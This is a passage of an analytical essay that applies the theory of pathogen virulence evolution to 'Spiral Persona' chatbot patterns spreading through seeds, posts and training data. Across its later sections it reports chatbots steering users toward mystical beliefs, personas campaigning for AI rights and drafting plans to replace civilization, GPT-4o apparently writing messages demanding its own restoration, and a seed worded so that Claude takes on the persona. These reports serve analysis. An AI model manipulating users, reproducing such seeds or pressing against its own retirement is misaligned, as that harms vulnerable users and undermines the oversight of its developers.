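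A pathogen may also harm hosts that play no part in sustaining it. In South America, myxoma virus persists in the tapeti, but it has also killed laboratory and domestic European rabbits there since at least 1896. Kerr and colleagues say these outbreaks seem to have died out without establishing a continuing chain of infection. The deaths therefore did not make the virus milder. Something similar may have happened with West Nile virus in American crows. Visher and colleagues report that selection favored a mutation that makes the virus more virulent in crows, possibly because of its effects in another bird or in the insects that carry it. A chatbot user who finds a seed online and never posts anything would be like the laboratory rabbits. If the pattern spreads through other people's posts, what happens to this user doesn't affect which version becomes common.

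Evolution inside a single host can also change the amount of harm. Frank suggests bacterial meningitis as an example, but HIV is better documented. In *Virulence and pathogenesis of HIV-1 infection*, Fraser, Lythgoe and colleagues describe an apparent conflict between the virus's rapid evolution inside a patient and selection for spread between people. If the viral load is already above the level that maximizes spread between people, a variant that copies itself faster can outcompete the others inside the patient, bring on AIDS sooner and reduce the number of people the patient infects.

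Evolution inside a host doesn't always increase harm. Many mutations that hide HIV from the immune system also slow its growth. Blanquart and colleagues best matched the Ugandan trend by assuming that evolution inside patients slightly lowered viral load overall. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether a saved persona will become more harmful as one user keeps revising it.

### Ebert and Bull's criticism

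Ebert and Bull criticized the trade-off model in their 2003 paper *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*. They objected that very few pathogens had been shown to fit the model, and that it reduces the evolution of harm to two quantities when many others, such as the host's immune response, may affect the outcome. They also argued that a host's death usually harms the pathogen only weakly and indirectly.

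Ebert and Bull questioned "virulence management", the idea that public health measures could make pathogens evolve to be milder by changing how they spread. According to Kennedy, they thought this impractical where it relied on the trade-off, and proposed selecting against harm directly instead. The chatbot equivalent of virulence management would be to discourage public posting and wait for milder patterns to take over. The direct approach would be to find and remove the patterns that hurt people.

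Defenders of the model reply that evidence is scarce because the experiments are difficult. A good test needs many strains that differ in harm and must track transmission through the whole infection. Cressler and colleagues add that few of the experiments presented as tests measured the host's death rate, transmission rate or recovery rate. The finch study has since partly met these requirements. It also weakens an older objection, that the trade-off can't operate when symptoms don't depend on the number of pathogens.

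Another reply, which Cressler and colleagues take from Frank and Schmid-Hempel, is that critics expect the wrong kind of prediction from the model. The model predicts whether harm should rise or fall when conditions change, not how harmful a given parasite should be. Researchers can test that prediction by comparing populations of the same parasite or of close relatives.

Douglas's prediction ranks routes by harm but doesn't estimate how harmful each one is. Such a comparison works only if the same trade-off applies to all the routes being compared. That is doubtful for chatbot patterns, because what brings one user back every night may be quite different from what makes strangers copy a post.

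The defenders are right that missing evidence doesn't refute the model, but their reply is less useful to someone who wants to apply the model elsewhere. If biologists can rarely measure the trade-off even in animals they can infect on purpose, nobody should assume it exists in chatbots.

### The cost of being noticed

Kennedy offers a different explanation for the weak evidence, which is that researchers have been looking at the wrong cost. Let F be the share of infections that kill the host. If recovery and background death rates stay the same, the reproduction number is proportional to

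β(1 − F)(1 − fD)

where fD is again the share of spread that detection prevents.

The middle term shows that how much a pathogen loses by killing hosts depends on how deadly it already is. The loss is tiny for something like a cold, but if a virus goes from killing 90% of its hosts to killing 95%, the share that survives halves, and transmission would have to double to compensate. This helps explain why the clearest support for the trade-off comes from pathogens such as myxoma and untreated HIV, which kill most of the hosts they infect.

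A one-percentage-point rise in the detection rate reduces spread as much as the same rise in the death rate, and detection happens much more often. If a new variant of a five-day infection keeps people at home for one of those days, most people would call it mild, but it must transmit 25% more on the other four days to spread as much as the original.

Kennedy collects several measurements of how much infection changes hosts' behavior. People with flu-like illness in the 2009 pandemic cut their daily contacts by 75%. In a survey of men diagnosed with sexually transmitted diseases, 71% changed their behavior in ways that would reduce spread. Healthy guppies avoided infected ones, and encounters between them were half as long as usual. Kennedy concludes that detection often harms a pathogen as much as killing 20% to 80% of its hosts would.

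These figures come from a small number of studies, some of which injected animals with a substance that causes symptoms without infection. In the 2009 study, people with symptoms caused two-thirds of transmission despite having far fewer contacts. Symptoms also reduce transmission less if hosts spread the disease before anyone can notice it. Kennedy argues partly by elimination, reasoning that something must be keeping common colds mild and that it can't be deaths. Another possible explanation is that cold viruses have little room to become more transmissible, but Kennedy considers this implausible.

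Host death and detection can both limit virulence, but they can lead to opposite predictions. Kennedy's example is a drug that partly reduces both symptoms and spread. If host death limits virulence, the drug makes being virulent less of a disadvantage, so the pathogen may become more virulent. If detection limits it, the most virulent strains are the ones that prompt people to get the drug, so the drug may favor milder strains.

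Kennedy suggests that better detection could therefore select against virulence, provided that more harmful strains remain easier to detect. Chatbot patterns may not meet this condition. A joint manifesto signed with emoji is easy to spot and may do its writer no harm, while a user who gradually stops seeing friends may attract no attention. If moderators removed whatever looked strange, they might select for patterns that look normal, whether or not those were safer.

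### What carries over to other systems

Two parts of the theory apply to anything copied with inherited differences: versions that leave more copies tend to become more common, and harm holds a version back only if it interrupts the copying. In pathogens, it is also reasonable to expect faster growth inside the host to bring more harm and faster spread. A chatbot pattern doesn't multiply inside a user. The nearest equivalent might be hours of conversation per day, but nobody has shown that more hours bring both more harm and faster spread.

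Everything else has to be measured anew. A researcher would have to compare many versions of a pattern and record how many new users or conversations each one starts per week, how long its users continue, and how badly they are hurt. When the harm occurs also matters, since harm that comes after most of the posting may not limit the spread. So does the response of friends, moderators and companies, which could easily reduce a pattern's spread more than losing the user would. As with viral load in couples, the researcher would also have to check whether a new case resembles the one it came from.

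Fenner's method could help with part of this. The original myxoma strain and unselected laboratory rabbits both remained available, so researchers could tell changes in the virus apart from changes in the rabbits. Seeds are text, so they are easy to keep. Running seeds from different months on one unchanged language model would show whether the patterns had changed or only the models people were using. Finding out how the seeds affect people would still require following users over time.

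## Whether the route of spread predicts harm

Even if chatbot patterns face a trade-off between harm and spread, Douglas's ranking also requires that the route of spread determine how harmful a pattern becomes. Biologists have made similar claims about parasites since the 1980s. They have tested these claims for some routes by forcing a parasite to spread by a single route and measuring its harm some generations later.

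### From parent to offspring

Parasites spread vertically when they pass from parent to offspring, and horizontally when they pass between other hosts. A parasite that spreads only vertically leaves copies only if its host survives and breeds, so it leaves fewer copies when it harms its host. Horizontal spread weakens this link and should therefore lead to more harmful parasites. Private relationships seem closer to vertical spread than to direct contact, which is what Douglas compared them to, because a private pattern moves from one conversation to the next without leaving its user.

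Cressler and colleagues found strong support for the prediction in field comparisons and experiments. Two of the experiments used f1, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and slows its growth without killing it. An infected cell passes the virus to its daughter cells and releases particles that can infect other cells. Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991), in *Selection of benevolence in a host–parasite system*, found that the less damaging variants outcompeted the others when the virus could spread only to daughter cells, but not when it could also infect new cells.

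In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) made the virus alternate between the two routes, with vertical phases eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. The virus that infected new cells more often evolved to produce more particles and to slow its hosts' growth more. Because harm and output rose together, the experiment supports the trade-off as well as the effect of the route.

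*An Empirical Study of the Evolution of Virulence* (Stewart, Logsdon and Kelley, 2005) reports a similar result for barley stripe mosaic virus. After four generations of horizontal spread between barley plants, the virus was nearly twice as infectious and did almost three times as much harm. Three generations of vertical spread then cut the harm by 40% and made vertical spread 16% more successful. But the amount of virus in a plant didn't predict how much harm it did, so faster growth inside the host doesn't explain the changes. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, cucumber mosaic virus became milder under vertical spread, although its hosts also evolved more resistance.

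Horizontal spread doesn't always make a parasite harmful. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) studied M13, a close relative of f1, in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*. In their initial tests, infected bacteria reproduced faster than uninfected ones, and opportunities to infect new cells didn't select for a virulent virus.

Most vertically transmitted parasites can also spread horizontally. Cressler and colleagues report that models of these parasites predict less harm as the parasite becomes common, because few uninfected hosts remain and most new infections pass from parent to offspring. The prediction assumes that a host infected with one strain can't catch another. Similarly, a chatbot pattern that had reached nearly everyone receptive to it would depend more on keeping its current users than on reaching new ones, even if its current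 users kept posting.

However, a virus that spreads through seeds needs a plant healthy enough to produce them, whereas a private chatbot pattern needs only conversations with the chatbot, and an isolated user may have more of them.

A private pattern also has little time to evolve. Cressler and colleagues write that parasites that spread only vertically should be very rare because they are likely to go extinct. If a pattern never leaves its user, it ends when that user loses interest, and any mildness it has evolved is lost. The next private case starts from whatever the model produces. The laboratory viruses, by contrast, had several generations to change, and each generation passed on what it had gained.

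Douglas also predicts that strains will specialize by route. The barley virus did so to some extent, since the horizontally spread virus became worse at vertical spread and the vertically spread virus became worse at infecting other plants. But *The evolution of transmission mode* points out that a parasite would do best if it could use every route, and it reports no known estimates of the genetic correlations that would show how often being good at one route makes a parasite worse at another. It isn't obvious that a chatbot pattern would have to specialize, since the same persona could keep its user happy and write manifestos that attract strangers.

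### Carriers

If Ewald's argument about mosquitoes and bedridden patients is right, insect-borne diseases should be deadlier than others. When he compared human diseases, he found that they tended to be.

*Parasite Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Virulence* (Day, 2001) turned this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, harming the host reduces spread in two ways: hosts die sooner, and sick hosts meet fewer others while they are alive. At the best level of virulence for the parasite, these two losses together exactly cancel the benefit of being more infectious at each contact.

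In the earlier worked example, the best virulence for the long infection was 0.02 per day, counting only the transmission lost when hosts die. If every extra 0.01 of virulence also cut the host's contacts by about 40%, the best virulence would fall to about 0.008. If mosquitoes spread the infection and bit sick and healthy people equally often, illness would no longer reduce transmission, and the best virulence would return to 0.02.

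This supports Ewald only if the routes don't differ in other ways, and Day shows that a difference in timing can change the result. If most mosquitoes are infected late in the host's illness, the host has to survive until then, which favors milder strains. Depending on the size of each effect, insect-borne parasites could evolve to be either more or less harmful than parasites that spread directly.

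Cressler and colleagues conclude that Ewald's prediction isn't valid in general. They describe the evidence as mixed, with supporting correlations in some human diseases but little sign of the underlying trade-off in plant diseases spread by carriers.

It is also unclear what corresponds to the mosquito in the analogy with platform evangelism. If it is the platform, which takes a post to readers the user will never meet, then the user is the sick person in bed. But a sick person doesn't have to do anything to be bitten, whereas the user has to write or at least paste something. If the user is the mosquito, carrying the pattern from one chatbot conversation to another, the theory instead predicts less harm to the user. Ewald expected parasites to be milder in the carrier than in the main host, since a sick mosquito can't fly far. Formal models don't support that as a general rule either, and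 Cressler and colleagues knew of no study that had compared the harm a parasite does to its carrier and to its main host.

### Survival outside the host

Some parasites leave particles in soil or water, or on surfaces, that can infect someone long after the host has died. One might expect such parasites to be very harmful, since they no longer depend on a living host. Bonhoeffer, Lenski and Ebert (1996) called this idea "the curse of the pharaoh", after the death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. The same idea underlies Douglas's view that training-data seeding allows the most harm.

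Bonhoeffer and colleagues checked it with a model in which living hosts shed particles and new hosts catch the disease only from these particles. Suppose a host sheds θ(ν) particles a day, which depends on virulence, ν. A particle lasts 1/δ days on average, and σS is the number of hosts it infects per day. If we ignore the few particles used up in infecting hosts, the reproduction number is

R0 = [θ(ν) / (μ + ν + γ)] × [σS / δ]

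The first bracket is the number of particles that a host sheds over the whole infection, and the second is the number of new cases that each particle causes. Virulence appears only in the first bracket and the particles' lifespan only in the second. Making particles last 100 times longer therefore multiplies the R0 of every strain by 100, and the strain that was best before is still best. The best virulence satisfies

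θ′(ν) / θ(ν) = 1 / (μ + ν + γ)

where θ′(ν) is the slope of θ(ν). The particles' lifespan, 1/δ, has dropped out.

The intuition is wrong because it leaves out the particles that a dead host would have shed if it had lived longer. Those particles would have lasted just as long as the ones it did shed, so longer particle survival makes both more valuable by the same factor.

The same reasoning applies to published text. A manifesto may stay online for years after its author breaks down, but the breakdown also prevents later manifestos that could have lasted just as long. The permanence of text is therefore not enough to make training-data seeding favor harm. Douglas's argument is stronger if later posts from the same user add little, for instance because a few copies of a text are enough to influence a model. Losing the user would then barely reduce the pattern's spread.

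#### When survival does matter

The result depends on the model's assumptions, including a steady number of cases. Bonhoeffer and colleagues found that during an epidemic, longer-lasting particles can favor more harmful strains.

*The curse of the pharaoh hypothesis* (Gandon, 1998) drops another assumption, that each host carries only one strain. In Gandon's model, a particle fails to infect a host with probability c, and a particle that has failed survives to try again with probability s. Its chance of eventually infecting a host is (1 − c)/(1 − cs). If c is 0.9, this chance is 10% when failed particles never survive and 53% when 90% of them do. When survival raises the chance of infection, more hosts carry several unrelated strains, which favors faster exploitation of the host, as in Frank's model. If c is only 0.1, survival has little effect, because the same 90% survival rate raises the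 chance only from 90% to 99%.

Gandon also found that longer survival makes parasites milder when each host carries a single strain and the strains that send out more particles do less harm.

*Virulence evolution via host exploitation and toxin production in spore-producing pathogens* (Day, 2002) points out that when a parasite also spreads by direct contact, longer-lasting particles account for a larger share of the total spread. Day expects spread through particles to favor more harm than direct contact does, because even a bedridden host can contaminate the surroundings. Parasites that spread only through particles should therefore be more harmful than those that spread only by contact, but how long the particles last makes no difference to how harmful either kind is.

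*The curse of the Pharaoh revisited* (2011) also models parasites that use both routes. It finds that environmental spread can favor more virulence when direct spread is low. When direct spread is more efficient, there can be two stable levels of virulence, so the routes alone don't determine how harmful a parasite becomes. The same might be true of chatbot patterns that spread through both live discussion and training data.

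#### Tests

Walther and Ewald (2004) compared 16 human respiratory pathogens in *Pathogen survival in the external environment and the evolution of virulence*. Those that survived longer outside the body tended to kill a larger share of patients. Smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium are both durable and deadly, while common cold viruses are neither. But as Cressler and colleagues note, such comparisons don't control for other influences on virulence, such as how often one strain can displace another in a host.

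Cholera seems to fit as well. Patients too ill to move can still contaminate drinking water, so Ewald expected cleaner water to favor milder strains. According to the science journalist Carl Zimmer, Ewald found that cholera strains in Chile produced less and less toxin during the 1990s, while in Ecuador the highly toxic strains took over. Cressler and colleagues describe a broader comparison by Ewald, in which strains from places or periods with better sanitation were less virulent. These are correlations too, and countries differ in more than sanitation.

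Viruses that infect *E. coli* show the opposite pattern. Among 16 of them, those that multiplied fastest inside the bacteria survived worst outside. According to *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships*, the difference was linked to the thickness of the virus's shell and how densely its DNA was packed. In *Experimental selection reveals a trade-off between fecundity and lifespan*, García-Villada and Drake (2013) selected three populations of another *E. coli* virus for faster reproduction, and its particles became less durable.

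The 22 listed studies, which together showed no common relationship between virulence and transmission, include both experiments and mathematical models. Ten report a trade-off, in which parasites that do better inside the host do worse outside it. Six found no relationship, and five found that the result depended on conditions. The remaining study, a mathematical model, found a positive relationship for parasites that must kill their host to spread and a trade-off for those shed by living hosts. None of the 22 found the consistently positive relationship that the curse of the pharaoh hypothesis predicts.

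A separate meta-analysis by Rafaluk-Mohr found only eight usable datasets. In those, virulence and persistence seemed to rise together in bacteria and fungi but to trade off in viruses. The best test would be an experiment that directly varied how much a parasite spread through its environment, but Cressler and colleagues knew of none.

### Local and long-distance spread

Hosts that mix only with their neighbors should end up with milder parasites. An aggressive strain soon infects everyone nearby and runs out of hosts, while a milder strain still has uninfected hosts around it. A strain's nearby competitors are also likely to be its close relatives, so mildness helps other copies of the same strain. When hosts or parasites travel widely, an aggressive strain can keep reaching new hosts, and milder strains lose these advantages.

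Boots and Mealor (2007) tested this in *Local interactions select for lower pathogen infectivity*, using a virus that spreads when moth larvae eat infected corpses. They kept some larvae in stiffer food, which made it harder for them to move around. The virus from these populations evolved to be less infectious, meaning it killed a smaller percentage of the larvae exposed to it.

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) did a similar experiment in *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen 'tragedy of the commons'*. They grew *E. coli* and a virus that kills it in plates of small wells and regularly moved samples between wells. When samples went only to neighboring wells, the virus evolved to exploit the bacteria more slowly. When samples could go to any well, more aggressive versions of the virus outcompeted the others.

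Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015), in *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, combined local spread with vertical transmission. Their virus, lambda, can insert itself into a bacterium's DNA and pass to the daughter cells, which are then immune to further infection. This mild form outcompeted a virulent mutant when spread was local, because the mutant kept encountering immune cells. The mutant won when the researchers mixed the population, which let it reach uninfected cells.

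Experiments that manipulate local spread have therefore produced fairly consistent results, though mostly in viruses of bacteria. How "local" a public post is depends on who reads it. A post on an open forum could reach strangers anywhere, but if its readers are mostly the same few hundred enthusiasts, a pattern that exhausts them soon runs out of hosts. A Discord server whose members rarely post elsewhere would be even more like the stiff food. The theory might therefore predict that a closed community differs more from a viral post than from a private chat.

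### Routes compared across human diseases

The experiments above compare versions of one parasite, but Leggett and colleagues compared different species, the 61 human pathogens mentioned earlier. They measured harm as the share of untreated cases that are fatal and recorded whether each pathogen enters the body through the lungs, the mouth or broken skin.

Inhaled pathogens and those that enter through wounds were both significantly deadlier than swallowed ones, and didn't differ significantly from each other. Differences in how much each route depends on a mobile host don't easily explain this. Swallowed pathogens can often travel through food or water from someone who never leaves the house, whereas many inhaled ones need people to be near each other, so on Ewald's reasoning the swallowed ones should, if anything, be deadlier.

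If harm evolves because it helps a pathogen spread, diseases with symptoms that aid transmission, such as coughing and diarrhea, should be deadlier than others. Leggett and colleagues found no such relationship, which also counts against the theory. They did find that pathogens that need only a few particles to start an infection were deadlier. These pathogens could often kill immune cells or survive inside them, which may explain part of the pattern regardless of how they spread between people.

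The data have several weaknesses. Doctors are more likely to study and record severe infections than mild ones. Growth rates came from laboratory cultures, and 50 of the 61 species were bacteria. The results also depend on which species are included. In a smaller earlier dataset from the same researchers, wound infections were deadlier than those in both other groups, but the difference between wound and inhaled infections disappeared when the researchers added more inhaled species.

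Leggett and colleagues don't think their results refute the trade-off. Different species attack the body in different ways, which may hide any effect of the route of spread. They contrast their results with Herre's study of nematode worms that live on fig wasps. The worm species have very similar lives but differ in how much opportunity they have to spread between unrelated wasps, and those with more opportunity harmed their hosts more.

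Comparisons of public and private chatbot patterns could run into the same problem, since differences between models or users could easily affect harm more than the route of spread does. A more informative comparison would be between versions of a single pattern, such as a persona that some users post about and others keep to themselves.

### Tolerating harm and favoring it

A route of spread tolerates harm if harming the host does little to reduce spread, and favors harm if the more harmful versions leave more copies. Mosquitoes, durable particles and training sets are all supposed to reduce how much spread is lost when the host is harmed, which is a reason to expect tolerance.

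The formula for R0 can show the difference with one small change. Let h be the daily rate at which users come to serious harm, and let c be the share of those users who stop spreading the pattern as a result. A breakdown that ends a private relationship would have c close to 1. If posts went on attracting people at the same rate without their author, c would be close to 0. The reproduction number is then

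R0 = β(h)S / (d + ch)

where d is again the rate at which cases end for reasons unrelated to harm. The table compares two assumptions about the transmission rate, β. In one, harm makes no difference to it. In the other, it follows the saturating curve from the earlier worked example, which gives a best level of harm of √(kd/c). As before, k is 0.04 and d is 0.01 per day.

| Share of harmed users who stop spreading the pattern (c) | Best harm rate if harm brings no extra spread | Best harm rate if harm and spread rise together |
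|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 per day |
| 25% | 0 | 0.04 per day |
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 per day |
| 0% | All rates do equally well | No upper limit |

Douglas's prediction is correct in the last column. In the middle column, harm may hinder a pattern's spread less, but it never helps the pattern spread. Selection against harm therefore weakens, and it stops at 0%. Harm could then drift up or down by chance, or change as a side effect of something else.

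In experiments with bacteria, such changes have gone in both directions. The insect-killing bacteria became deadlier when Chapuis and colleagues grew them without insects. But in an experiment by Mikonranta and colleagues, another bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*, became less harmful to fruit flies once there was no longer selection for transmission between hosts.

During an epidemic, too, selection for faster transmission raises virulence only when the two increase together, according to *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*. The last column also assumes that the same curve applies to public and private patterns. If harm helped a pattern keep one user but not attract readers, private patterns could become more harmful than public ones.

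Harm itself can also help a pathogen spread. Day considers a toxin whose only effect is to kill the host, in a pathogen that releases particles when the host dies. The toxin is an advantage only if those particles cause more new cases than the host would have caused by living until it recovered. If a living host causes 0.2 new cases a day and recovers after ten days on average, the particles released at its death must cause more than two new cases. If death releases no particles, the toxin is never an advantage, however long the particles shed by living hosts survive.

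Day's condition can be used to test Douglas's suggestion that a psychotic break helps a chatbot pattern spread by attracting attention. The break would have to bring in more new users than the user would have recruited by continuing to post until they lost interest. News coverage that reprinted the seed might do that, but coverage that only described what had happened to the user would probably put people off.

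## Whether chatbot behavior patterns are inherited and selected

The argument about routes assumes that chatbot patterns evolve, which requires inherited differences that affect how well they spread. Spiral Personas do differ. Many campaign for AI rights, some write plans for a successor to our civilization, and a few oppose Spiralism, the quasi-religious set of ideas that most of them promote. But in the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez attributes the anti-Spiral personas, and others that claim total sovereignty, to their users' own views. If every new user reshapes the persona, little of this variation will be inherited, and selection will have little to act on.

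### What a seed or spore passes on

The most striking evidence for inheritance comes from a user who commented on Lopez's post after a months-long episode with a Spiral Persona. The user had asked the chatbot to condense itself into a "personality sigil", a short text that would take up less context than a full transcript. The user reported that this text brought back the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Five different companies make those models, so the persona's particular character must have come from the sigil or the user.

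The user could easily have been the cause, having written the other half of every conversation, judged the likeness, and later agreed that the episode closely fitted mania. The sigil also worked poorly on OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They drifted back from the persona to their normal behavior.

The wording of a seed seems to affect whether it works. Another commenter wrote one in the style of Lopez's examples and saved it in the user preferences for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It worked when it included a line telling the model not to respond until it could "SEE". Without that line, Claude seemed to detect something odd and did not play the role. This was one person's informal trial, but selection needs small differences like this one, which people can copy and which affect how well a text works.

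Coded messages probably pass on much less. Lopez asked several models to translate a message made of emoji and other symbols. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 found roughly similar themes, such as freeing the mind from restrictions and healing through connection. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help us think, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it. Lopez concluded that the symbols communicate something, but with poor fidelity.

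A seed might also work without passing on anything specific. A third commenter gave two models text from a random generator of New Age prose, and both replied with more mysticism. The commenter then scrambled passages from two mystical books until they no longer made sense, and this text didn't produce a Spiral Persona in any model tried. So the trigger may need to be fairly coherent, but it doesn't have to come from another Spiral Persona. Douglas grants in a footnote to *Persona Parasitology* that prions may be a better comparison than viruses.

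### Cases without a seed

Lopez thought that most cases began without a seed. According to the account for CivAI, GPT-4o would start promoting Spiralism with little encouragement, using consistent themes and terms. Some users were upset to find their own insights in other people's posts and assumed that someone had leaked or stolen them. We would expect this if one model was giving many people the same ideas.

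The vast majority of cases started on GPT-4o, which also suggests that the model matters more than the seed. GPT-4o's popularity explains part of this, since it handled about 65% of ChatGPT queries, according to a figure Lopez cites. But seeds and spores also work on other companies' models, so if they had caused most of the cases, more should have started on those models.

TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez also induced similar behavior in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, months before the wave. The model therefore can't have learned the behavior from the posts of 2025. However, Lopez was deliberately trying to produce it, so the result doesn't show that the model would have behaved this way with an ordinary user. The article also cites Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about the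 model's identity made models drift from their usual assistant persona far more than coding and writing did. Many users could therefore have produced similar personas by asking similar questions.

Mystical characters also turned up in earlier models. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* describes one called Leilan, a moon or mother goddess who often appeared when people typed the name "petertodd" into a version of ChatGPT. Some of Lopez's commenters think the Spiral Personas descend from such characters, whose traits reached later models through training data. The Gemma result doesn't rule this out, because people were publishing chatbot mysticism well before August 2024. But even if this is right, the models inherited a general tendency, which wouldn't explain why one Spiral Persona should resemble the particular case it came from.

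An experiment could separate these influences. Biologists sometimes have one parent raise another's young to see whether the young grow up to resemble their biological parents or the ones that raised them. A researcher could similarly give each of twenty seeds to several models, have the same scripted users talk to all of them, and ask judges who don't know which seed was used to group the resulting personas. The differences would be inherited if the groups matched the seeds, but mostly not inherited if they matched the models or the scripted users. The researcher could then estimate how much of the variation comes from the seed as a single figure, like the estimate for HIV and viral load.

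### How long the chains are

Even if seeds pass on differences faithfully, selection requires chains of cases long enough for those differences to add up. Suppose spontaneous cases arise at a steady rate and each case causes R new ones on average, where R is below 1. Then 1,000 spontaneous cases lead to 1,000R further cases, which lead to 1,000R² more, and so on, for a total of 1,000/(1 − R). Spontaneous cases make up 1 − R of that total, and cases that people caught from others make up the remaining R.

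Lopez gives no figure for the share of cases that arise spontaneously, saying only "usually", so the shares in the table are only illustrations. A chain here means one spontaneous case and all the cases that descend from it. The last column compares an ordinary version of the pattern with one that causes 50% more new cases, assuming both arise spontaneously equally often.

| Spontaneous share | R | Average cases per chain | Cases three steps down, per 1,000 chains | Advantage of a version that spreads 50% better |
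|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1 | 6% more cases |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 16 | 20% more cases |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.7 | 64 | 50% more cases |

If nine in ten cases are spontaneous, a version that spreads 50% better ends up only 6% more common. In unbroken chains, the same advantage would multiply at every step and make the version about 58 times as common after ten steps. The advantage can't build up like this in short chains, because almost every new case starts from the model's own output. Selection could still matter somewhat if the spontaneous share were closer to 60%.

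The calculation could underestimate R. If spontaneous cases are increasing, the cases they cause lag behind, so the share caught from others is lower than R. Some cases may also look spontaneous when they aren't. Someone who reads about an awakened AI on Reddit and then asks ChatGPT whether it is conscious has arguably caught the pattern from the post, but the transcript would contain no seed, and Lopez had few transcripts to check. Such cases could be common, but they would inherit very little, since only the reader's question passes from one chatbot to the other.

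R is also an average, and a few people may cause far more cases than others. Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* mentions a popular influencer who created a custom AI model and claimed it would unlock cosmic mysteries. Such a person could start hundreds of cases, but if few of the people affected passed anything on, most chains would end after one step.

R is unlikely to have stayed above 1 for long. If it had, each round of cases would have been bigger than the last, and spontaneous cases would have become a small minority. Lopez's observations of the communities also suggest a low R. Many of the subreddits had about ten subscribers, only the creator posted regularly, and posts got one upvote or none. Users rarely wrote about anyone else's AI, which was one of Lopez's main reasons for doubting that the pattern was spreading from person to person. Brinsa's *A Religion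 With No Church* (2026) similarly describes many accounts that drew little or no engagement.

Chains of copies can be much longer within one person's conversations than in public. A user who restores a persona every day for three months makes about 90 copies in a row, and may revise the saved description along the way. Private use may therefore allow more rounds of selection, but few versions compete, and the results are lost if the user stops without sharing them.

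### What happened when GPT-4o went away

If the pattern could sustain itself by spreading between people, it should have survived the loss of the model that started most cases. OpenAI unintentionally tested this when it withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. Users campaigned for its return, and an OpenAI employee known as "roon" said GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for it. OpenAI restored the model for Plus and Team subscribers on August 9, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. It retired the model again in February 2026.

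Published reports of the effect seem to disagree because they start from different dates. Lopez's March 2026 article for CivAI mentions only the August withdrawal and says that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting about the Spiral since then. In August 2026 TechRepublic reported that posts fell sharply after the February retirement, but that about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active. The two figures are compatible, since half stopping leaves half active. If TechRepublic's figure was a new count, the number of active accounts hardly changed between March and August, but it may just repeat Lopez's figure.

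The case numbers also need care. TechRepublic reports that Lopez estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, which is within the range Lopez guessed at the time. If the tracked accounts are only the 115 recorded cases, half of them would be fewer than 60 people.

TechRepublic and Brinsa both cite a report in The Verge, TechRepublic for the sharp fall in posts and Brinsa for the low engagement. AInauten News' *AI bots started a religion* (2026), a summary of that report dated August 6, describes a Reddit poster who called the Spiral a fundamental constant of reality and urged readers to spread the knowledge through books, scientific papers, social media, videos and music. At least some people were still recruiting, or their posts were still online.

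A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* considers the end of GPT-4o the clearest evidence against a self-spreading idea, because new cases seemed to stop forming at scale. That is plausible, but posts could have fallen either because spontaneous cases stopped appearing or because newer models were less susceptible, which would have reduced R. The second explanation would be compatible with a pattern that had spread from person to person until then. Telling the two apart would require counting new cases each month and checking how many began with a seed.

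The first withdrawal provides even weaker evidence because it lasted only two days for paying subscribers. Lopez saw the phenomenon slow noticeably in August 2025, but wrote in September that some cases appeared to have started since the withdrawal and that the total was probably still growing, though more slowly.

The accounts that stayed active show that a relationship with a Spiral Persona can outlast the model it began on, perhaps because users moved their personas with spores. In the R0 formula, these count as long infections. But an account that still posts about the Spiral a year later adds to R only if someone else picks up the pattern from it.

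### Training and planning as alternatives

The same commenter alternatively suggests that the behavior comes from training. Training data contains a lot of "vaguely spiritual nonsense", which some people find extremely engaging. A model trained to win users' approval could easily learn to produce such text when a conversation heads that way. With a bit more difficulty, it could learn to steer susceptible users toward it. The commenter thinks GPT-4o couldn't gradually change people's personalities to make them susceptible. On this view, spores and conversations between AIs are mostly decoration that makes the chats more interesting to users.

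An origin in training would explain why one model started most of the cases, why strangers received the same revelations, and why posts fell when the model was no longer available. It could also explain the sudden rise in April 2025 if the March 27 update was responsible, as Lopez suspects. The Gemma result suggests that GPT-4o's training isn't necessary for the behavior, though that training may have made the behavior much more likely to appear without prompting. If training is the main cause, harm should change when the models change, both for people who post and for people who don't, since both groups use the same models.

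Another commenter on Douglas's post goes further and argues that these entities don't evolve by natural selection. The commenter's reason is that training shapes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and computers then copy those weights without errors, so there are no mutations for selection to act on. This is true of the weights, but Douglas's replicator is the pattern, which models and people change whenever they rewrite a seed or a spore.

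The second commenter thinks parasitism may instead be a tactic that a capable reasoning system can choose when it suits its goals. Another commenter adds that biological parasites improve only through selection, whereas an AI could design a message directly if it could predict how people or other models would respond.

The base64 exchange that Lopez decoded shows some signs of planning. It includes a recruitment scheme with roles such as "Anchor Tester". A recruit's first task is to paste an "anchor", which Lopez believes is a seed, into several AI systems and report the results. If people did this, they could have improved the seeds by trial and error much faster than competition between posts would have. However, a language model might write the same plan because it was continuing a story about awakened AIs. Lopez describes the personas' plans for replacing civilization as very silly and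 not particularly realistic.

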